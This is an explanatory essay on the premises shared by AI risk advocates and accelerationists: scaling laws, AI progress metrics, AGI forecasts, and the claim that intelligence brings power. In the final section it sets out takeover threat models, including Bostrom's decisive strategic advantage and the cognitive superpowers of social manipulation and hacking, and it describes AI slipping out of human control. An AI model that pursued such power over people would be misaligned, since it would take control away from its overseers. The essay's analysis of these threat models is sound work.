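# Superintelligence premises shared by AI risk advocates and accelerationists

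## Who are the two camps, and which premises are they said to share?

Risk advocates believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they call for caution in building it. Their opponents call them "doomers". Accelerationists want AI to arrive as fast as possible. The two camps disagree over regulation and over who should run the companies that build AI, and some on each side see the other as a threat to humanity's future. Yet both seem to start from much the same premises, namely that general AI is near, that intelligence brings power, that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate, and that an enormous future depends on how this century goes.

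### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary in what they require, so two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may mean different systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and propose to test for it with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. They judged the systems of late 2025 narrower than an educated person overall, but far better at some tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a paper that collects such definitions, criticizes both for using humans as the measure of generality.

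Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Singal concedes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the term has no precise definition. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues find in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) that experts use it both for a system that beats the brightest individuals and for one that beats all of humanity's intelligence combined, which is much harder to achieve.

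Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) are wary of the word because, to them, it suggests lining up two well-defined things. People's goals, interests and preferences can conflict, and somebody has to choose among them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Risk advocates worry most that loss of control could lead to such an outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but experts disagree about how likely it is.

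### The risk advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He began among the optimists and, in Singal's word, "defected". His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in 2025. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the worry in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern neural networks, came to share the worry later and led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

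Some people who warn about AI also build it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* reports that he believes AI could wipe out humanity unless laboratories and governments guide its development carefully. Critics call this combination hypocrisy, according to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Max Tegmark thinks people like Amodei belong in a different camp. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, he divides safety advocates into two camps. Camp A believes that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and that its own company or country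 should therefore build it first. Camp B opposes racing at all, because it believes the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal to everyone.

His test is a pair of public statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it alongside people who wanted them to stop. A statement of 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tegmark says he offered it to the chief executive of every leading American AI company and none signed. (He does not think that salaries explain everything. An employee of one such company told him that he would sign if he did not fear for his career.)

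Some of the first people to comment on the post disputed the dividing line between the two camps. One favoured global coordination, and safety work in case it failed, but thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. He does not quite fit either camp. Another, who wrote as someone inside OpenAI, would not sign because he found the ban vague and expected it to push development into secrecy.

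Events have also blurred Tegmark's division. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), an NPR guide, reports that Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. The executives' position is still some way from Camp B, since they asked everyone to race more slowly, not to stop racing.

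### The accelerationists

The word "accelerationism" is older than the present movement. According to La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza*, the British philosopher Nick Land argued in his writings for accelerating capitalism towards a technological singularity, and saw democracy as slowing this down.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began as a handful of posts on Twitter. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, one user announced on 31 May 2022 that he had just invented a new philosophy "with the boys" and tagged three others. One of the three, "swarthy", published a newsletter the same day explaining that e/acc was neither effective altruism nor the existing right-wing accelerationism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible with given resources, and one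 wing of it worries a great deal about AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, another of the three, "Beff Jezos", introduced e/acc to his own followers, several of whom asked what it was. He answered on 1 June that machine-learning engineers had had enough of technocrats who wanted to be AI's gatekeepers.

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic. On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations which capture more energy. They trust markets over central control because they think nobody can steer a system as complex as civilisation from the top. They want intelligence to spread to the stars, and say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and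 life". They call the limit of this process the technocapital singularity, and a footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

Marc Andreessen brought money and political reach to the accelerationist camp. He heads the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world, and published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" later that year. He put "e/acc" in his Twitter biography, but many of his current allies are better described as the technology right. McQue writes that both groups want AI free of regulation, but that the technology right also has a nationalist aim, American victory over China. She counts David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, among the technology right. She also reports that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded a political action committee,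 Leading the Future, to back candidates friendly to AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, has joined them in opposing a slowdown.

### People who fit badly

Many people fall between the camps, and risk advocates are often enthusiastic about technology other than advanced AI. Altman signed the extinction statement and has asked for regulation, but he runs a leading AI company. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both camps, collected more cases in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in between, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" human-level AI. When someone on Twitter asked for a name for people who are e/acc about everything but nuclear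 weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute replied that the name was "doomer".

Some people who share little of this outlook also oppose fast AI. McQue includes a populist right, led by Steve Bannon, whose complaints concern jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a conference with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. McQue's guide also includes AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru, who think that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way, and a group who regard AI as a "normal technology" and reject both utopia and doom. McQue classes Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, which is debatable, since he founded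 the overlapping but distinct rationalist movement. Sorting people by social circle will keep producing cases like his, so it works better to sort them by what they believe about AI.

### The four premises

Four beliefs recur in the writings of both camps. In wording that a member of either could accept, they are these:

1. Scaling (more computation, more data and larger models, in training or in use) will lead to AGI soon, within years or at most a few decades.
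2. Intelligence brings power, and a large enough lead in intelligence would let its holder prevail over everyone else.
3. Once AI can do AI research, it could produce better AI at an ever faster rate, until it meets some outside limit.
4. What people do about AI this century will go far towards deciding whether a vast civilisation spreads beyond Earth, and what kind of civilisation it is.

A person who accepts all four claims may expect either paradise or death. The "holder" in the second claim is deliberately vague. It could be a government, a company, or the AI, and it matters a great deal which one has the lead. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

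The claims are logically separate. One person may expect AGI by 2030 but doubt the intelligence explosion, because research depends on chips and experiments as well as ideas. Another may accept both but think that later generations will determine the cosmic future, or that people will never leave the solar system in large numbers. Someone may also believe that a superintelligence would be irresistible but is two centuries away. A person can even believe this century is decisive without thinking AI is the main reason. In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom ties most of the biggest existential risks to future technologies in general, including those that could alter human biology.

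The four premises support one another. Amadori and colleagues explain that if AI takes over AI research, the leader's better systems do better research, so a small lead grows by itself and rivals cannot catch up. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion will therefore find it easier to believe that the leader could gain decisive power. But the premises are less likely to all be true than they may seem. If each has an 80 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. The links between them raise that number, but never above the probability of the least likely premise.

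Amadori and colleagues divide experts among three doctrines, and their taxonomy shows that some experts accept only some of the premises. According to the dominance doctrine, superintelligence will come soon, its makers can control it, and whoever gets it first can easily disarm all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clear example of someone who holds this view. According to the extinction doctrine, superintelligence will arrive about as soon and be about as powerful, but its makers won't be able to control it because nobody will have solved alignment in time. Yudkowsky clearly holds this view. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will do much or most of the work that people now do, while states and economies remain recognisable. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but dismisses their fears, belongs to this group.

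Dominance and extinction thus both include the first three premises, and neither needs the fourth. A general can hold the dominance doctrine while caring only about the balance of power in 2035, and not about other galaxies. The replacement doctrine does not include decisive power, and most of its adherents also drop the premise that AGI is coming soon. Amadori and colleagues place Altman and Amodei partly under replacement, even though both men expect dramatic progress within a few years, because their essays describe AI taking over most jobs and speeding up science without overturning the political order. They also cite Andreessen under replacement, for the view that automation will make existing goods almost free and so create demand for new ones.

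Verdon fits none of the taxonomy's three categories. He expects intelligence to outgrow the human body, opposes top-down control, and does not regard the outcome as a catastrophe. The taxonomy comes from staff of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and of the AI company Conjecture. They seem not to have planned for someone who expects humans to lose their central place and welcomes it. They admit that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge.

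### Torres's claim

Torres argues that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres imagines a map of ideologies, five feet by five feet, on which the two are about an inch apart and both are three feet from AI ethics.

Torres's comparison is between accelerationism and longtermism, the wing of effective altruism that holds improving the far future to be a key moral priority, because most people who could ever live would live then. Torres finds that Verdon and the longtermists William MacAskill and Toby Ord agree that civilisation should grow and settle space, that stagnation is dangerous and that consciousness must survive. Neither side insists that the survivors be biological. Torres acknowledges differences between the two but treats them as disagreements within one family of views. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe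 from AGI at "zero or near zero", which no longtermist worried about AGI would accept. Accelerationists want government to stay out, while longtermists usually distrust regulation but make an exception for AGI. They also aim to maximise different things, energy use for e/acc and moral value for longtermists.

In 2023 Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for the bundle of ideas from which they think both camps descend. The first letter stands for transhumanism, the project of using technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and the last for longtermism. They meant the term as criticism, but a columnist in Prospect noted that Andreessen proudly applied it to himself. Torres repeated the thesis to Religion News Service in May 2026, for *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, saying that both camps have the same ultimate goal, a civilisation across many galaxies,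 and disagree about timing.

Torres, a former transhumanist who now considers both camps dangerous, is not a neutral source. The evidence also covers only part of each camp. It comes from Verdon and Andreessen on one side and from MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom on the other. It may not apply to Hinton or Bengio, who came to their fears through computer science, or to Sacks and Huang, who talk about China and markets. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and leaves out other strands in the history of AI.

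In the same article, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objected more specifically that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone, or else to take the asteroid belt apart and build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's energy. Brennan grants that the two groups hold similar views in many other ways. But if that reading of Andreessen is right, the accelerationist with the most money and political influence does not hold the premises that make AI look like a matter of life and death. Torres's claim that the two camps are nearly identical would then fit Verdon's circle far better than the people who fund the campaign.

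## Do both camps expect general AI soon from scaling?

The belief that scaling leads to AGI soon combines three claims: more computation and data lower a model's prediction error by a predictable amount, lower error brings general ability, and companies will reach the necessary scale within years. The first has by far the most evidence, and someone can accept it while doubting the other two.

### From prediction error to ability

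A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these added losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34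 and b = 0.28.

The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table shows its calculated loss, followed by the loss after multiplying both numbers by ten and by ten again. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so each step takes about a hundred times as much computation as the last.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Computation | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss (L) |
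|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

As the compute budget for training a model grows, the optimal numbers of parameters and training tokens grow at nearly the same rate as each other, so it makes sense to increase both together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant, at around 20 to 1.

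Each hundredfold increase in computation divides the two penalties by the same factors, about 2.2 and 1.9, so the loss falls by less each time. The first increase lowers it by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06, and no amount of computation will take it below 1.69.

The published constants were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off the original chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their constants predict losses of about 1.97 and 1.89 for the first two rows of the table, a smaller improvement than the published constants give, but the curve has the same shape. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the fall in loss as smooth and predictable.

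But none of the terms in the formula stands for ability. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent (taking a geometric average), and a loss of 1.81 raises that to about 16 per cent. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the larger model can run a laboratory. Believers in scaling reply that a model learns the easy parts of prediction, such as grammar, early on, so the last few hundredths of loss depend on harder skills, such as following a proof well enough to predict its next line. This argument is reasonable, but it gives no way to predict which skill will appear at which loss.

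Hoffmann and colleagues tested the link between lower loss and ability. They compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger but was trained on far less text with about the same computation. Chinchilla predicted text better and scored higher on a set of exams in 57 subjects, with 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. Forecasters had expected the best model to score lower than that even more than a year later. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, so lower loss improved ability on average but not in every subject. The exams were also multiple-choice, and doing well on them is a long way from general intelligence.

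### Who holds the belief

Among risk advocates, the AI Futures Project most explicitly expects scaling to produce general AI soon. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasting model uses "effective compute", which counts both raw computation and improvements in the algorithms that use it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the first version of the model used measurements of AI's coding ability to estimate how much effective compute a company would need before it would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI.

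Amodei has believed in scaling for longer. He co-wrote the 2020 paper, led by Jared Kaplan, that popularised scaling laws for language models. The Chinchilla team later corrected the paper's advice on model size. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

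Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on scaling, though scaling affects how much time he thinks is left. He was warning about superintelligence years before anyone had built a large language model. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whether it was built by scaling today's models or by a method nobody has thought of yet.

The accelerationist side is harder to document. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes consciousness as "a simple phase transition achievable by more scale" and more optimisation. That is certainly a faith in scale, but it concerns consciousness, gives no date and does not mention language models. (A phase transition is a sudden change of state, like water freezing. The Chinchilla formula contains nothing of the kind.)

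In a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that deep learning had got predictably better with scale and that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. In *Three Observations*, the following year, he put a model's intelligence at roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, so each equal gain requires many times more resources than the one before. He thinks the gains are still worth it because the economic value of a little more intelligence grows so fast. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. He was probably wrong about the date, since Hendrycks and colleagues judged the systems of autumn 2025 narrower than a well-educated adult.

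Neither Altman nor Musk is a typical accelerationist. Altman signed the statement on extinction, and Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, then launched his own AI company. Accelerationists may have less need for the premise that scaling will soon produce AGI. Someone can want AGI as early as possible whether it is due in 2027 or 2060, but an emergency pause is much easier to justify if the emergency is near.

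### How fast AI has improved

Many of these forecasts rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives models tasks that people have also done and ranks the tasks by how long the people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

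In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The team had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

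Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it has recently been rising by about 14 points a year. Each five-point rise has corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon (at 80 per cent success), so this pace implies a doubling about every four months. The two measures agree, but both rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

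In 2026, AI scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March, the best model scored below 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent under more generous ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under standard conditions, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Under the more generous conditions, features that OpenAI designed for the model also let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

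ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games in its test have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. ARC Prize gave this caution when it launched the test, so it is not changing its standard after the fact.

The most startling results since then have been in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

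Yet in the same month METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. A model that can contribute to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis but cannot design a useful test seems too uneven in its abilities to be called generally intelligent.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models complete tasks from their own staff. At 80 per cent success, Naam puts the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist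 may be up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

Naam's comparison also has a problem, because a benchmark keeps the tasks the same, whereas employees choose what to delegate to the models. If they delegate harder work as the models improve, the horizon will seem to stand still while ability grows. Even so, the evidence from real work is a reason to hesitate before equating "a working week" on METR's chart with a week of somebody's job.

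### Is it still scaling?

The Chinchilla formula covers a model trained to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from two methods that the formula doesn't include. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. With longer reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more computation each time it runs.

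Reasoning has a large effect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without a chain of thought, so it could not write out its steps. Its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, roughly a hundred times shorter than a working week. The ratio is only rough, because the two sets of tasks differ and Astra came close to the top of this one. But the same project's earlier median prediction was that horizons without written reasoning would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. The underlying model has therefore also improved faster than expected.

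Under standard conditions, Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. It scored 35.2 per cent with the reasoning setting at "none", 17.5 at low effort and 62.7 at the maximum. Letting it keep its hidden reasoning between steps mattered more than reasoning effort on this test, and raised its score above 96 per cent at every setting.

METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in computation had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. This finding covers only the extra speed, and the underlying progress may still depend on ever more computation. Companies are also still interested in prediction error. According to Mowshowitz,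 OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has fallen over time and has proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss L, and in the worked example it falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

Whether all this confirms the scaling belief depends on how broadly one defines scaling. If it includes computation used for reinforcement learning and reasoning, as most believers now say, they have been largely right, because more computation, used in more ways, has kept producing more able systems. But the original idea was that ability would follow from better prediction of text, and part of the progress now comes from newer methods instead. Believers should also avoid defining scaling so broadly that it covers every successful method that uses a lot of computation, because then no result could count against their belief.

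The change of method also matters for generality. Text covers almost every human subject, so a model that gets better at predicting it might improve at almost anything. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. The belief that scaling will soon produce general AI now depends on skills learned from checkable work carrying over to other work, and METR's results on judgment suggest that so far they do so only in part.

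### The doubters and the dates

Many AI researchers never believed that scaling would soon produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field, and 76 per cent thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The question asked about scaling up current AI approaches in general, although Live Science describes it as being about large language models.

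The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings the report identified. The systems planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning after training, had no structured memory of past events, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. Yann LeCun's case against language models, the best-known one, starts from similar complaints.

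The 76 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, which do not build the largest models. AAAI (2025) let people choose which parts of the survey to answer (only 31 per cent took the part on robots and other AI with bodies), so the percentage probably covers fewer than 475 people. The panel also worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and several of the weaknesses on the list have shrunk since, most visibly in planning. The respondents could still be right, because if general AI needs reinforcement learning, better memory and other inventions, it will not have come from scaling the approaches they knew.

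Forecasts of dates are even harder to compare than opinions on method. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a popular forecasting site, requires robotics but not long projects or original scientific insight. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In a 2022 survey that used the same definition, 33 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political events, gave a median chance of only 25 per cent for AGI by 2048.

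The best recent survey of both groups is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026. Its median expert put AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. These years assume that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition newspapers tend to leave out. The median answer for how likely that was came to 80 per cent. Together, the two answers imply that the experts gave AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and about 20 per cent by 2039.

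The definition was also strict. It required a system on sale to the public to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of economically valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could do all of AI research but was a mediocre barrister would not meet it.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, but its dates have moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three of its researchers moved their forecasts later during 2025, and that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his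 median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave METR's faster trend as one reason. Another was that a new Claude model had impressed Kokotajlo, who now thought a one-year horizon would be enough, instead of a three-year one.

That last change shows how much a forecast depends on judgment, even when it looks like a straight line on a chart. The group said in August that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would amount to automated coding. It now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

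Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all revised their forecasts again in November, after METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, shares most of their fears but puts the chance of this in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that people are now treating a possibility as the expected course.

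Forecasters who expect slower progress have struggled to predict the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos at just over three hours. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, but if task length doubled every four months, AI would get there from Mythos's level in about half a year.

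A panel that underestimates AI progress over the next eight months may still be right about the next 25 years, especially if tasks whose results can be checked turn out to be easier for AI than other tasks. The 2027 and 2050 dates also differ partly because the first is for a single occupation and the second is for all of them. But that difference cannot explain a gap of two decades if an AI able to do AI research would soon learn the remaining jobs.

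## Why do both camps treat intelligence as power?

Both camps believe that whoever has a large enough lead in intelligence can prevail over everyone else. They therefore expect an AI that could do nearly all intellectual work to be far more than an excellent employee, though it might not be. Risk advocates usually begin their argument that intelligence brings power with the example of animals.

### From gorillas to world domination

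Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* quotes a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that people owe their power over other animals to intelligence, and that more intelligent machines could be very powerful relative to people. He gave the example of gorillas, which are much stronger than humans but whose survival now depends on what humans do. A critical essay in the magazine Palladium retells the argument with mastodons, sabre-toothed tigers and Neanderthals, all of which went extinct.

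The next step in the argument is that a mind far above ours would find technologies and strategies that nobody can foresee. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs when Spanish ships appeared off their coast. An Aztec trying to list the visitors' possible weapons would not have thought of guns. Risk advocates therefore don't think they have to explain exactly how an AI would win. A reader quoted in Richard Hanania's *Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"* made the same point with chess, saying he could predict that Magnus Carlsen would win without being able to predict Carlsen's moves.

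The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is an imperfect analogy for superintelligence. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had better weapons, they brought smallpox, and most of the army that took the Aztec capital came from local peoples who hated Aztec rule. So a small group with unfamiliar technology can bring down an empire, but it may need many human allies.

The last step in the argument is from a lead to dominance. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He thinks a small lead could be enough if AI improves fast once it reaches roughly human level. If going from human level to far beyond it takes three weeks, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival finishes months before the rival begins, whereas if it takes ten years, the rival stays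 close behind. Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter in a takeover: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and the ability to improve one's own intelligence. An AI that could improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five.

The same argument applies when a government holds the lead. Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some analysts' fear that a superintelligence might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the enemy's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence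 would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear could be dangerous even if it is unfounded, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent may be quick to attack in a crisis.

### The accelerationist version

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress". According to the manifesto, smarter people and societies do better on virtually every measure, and AI will raise the intelligence of both machines and people. Andreessen describes AI as a universal problem solver and concludes that slowing it down will cause deaths that it could have prevented. Like Bostrom, he uses a species analogy, writing that humans are "the apex predator; the lightning works for us". Bostrom's analogy has people about to lose that position, whereas Andreessen expects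 them to keep it and have AI work for them as lightning does.

Verdon's version is closer to Bostrom's. In the *Notes* he wrote with bayeslord, higher intelligence gives an organisation an advantage in finding and capturing resources. The claim is part of a larger argument from thermodynamics, but it makes sense without the physics. It describes a contest in which, if the more intelligent organisations capture more, the others are left with less.

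All these writers assume that more intelligence brings more ability to get what one wants, even far above the human level. That ability includes power over nature, such as being able to cure a disease or make energy cheap, which is the only kind Andreessen's hopes require. It also includes power over people, which means being able to make them do something or stop them from interfering, and Bostrom's fears depend on this kind.

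Power over nature and power over people often appear together in claims about AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that AI could soon become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, and also that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Power over nature can be converted into power over people, because inventions include weapons and inventors can get rich. But the conversion is not automatic because, unlike a virus that someone is designing a vaccine against, a parliament can notice what an AI company is doing and pass a law.

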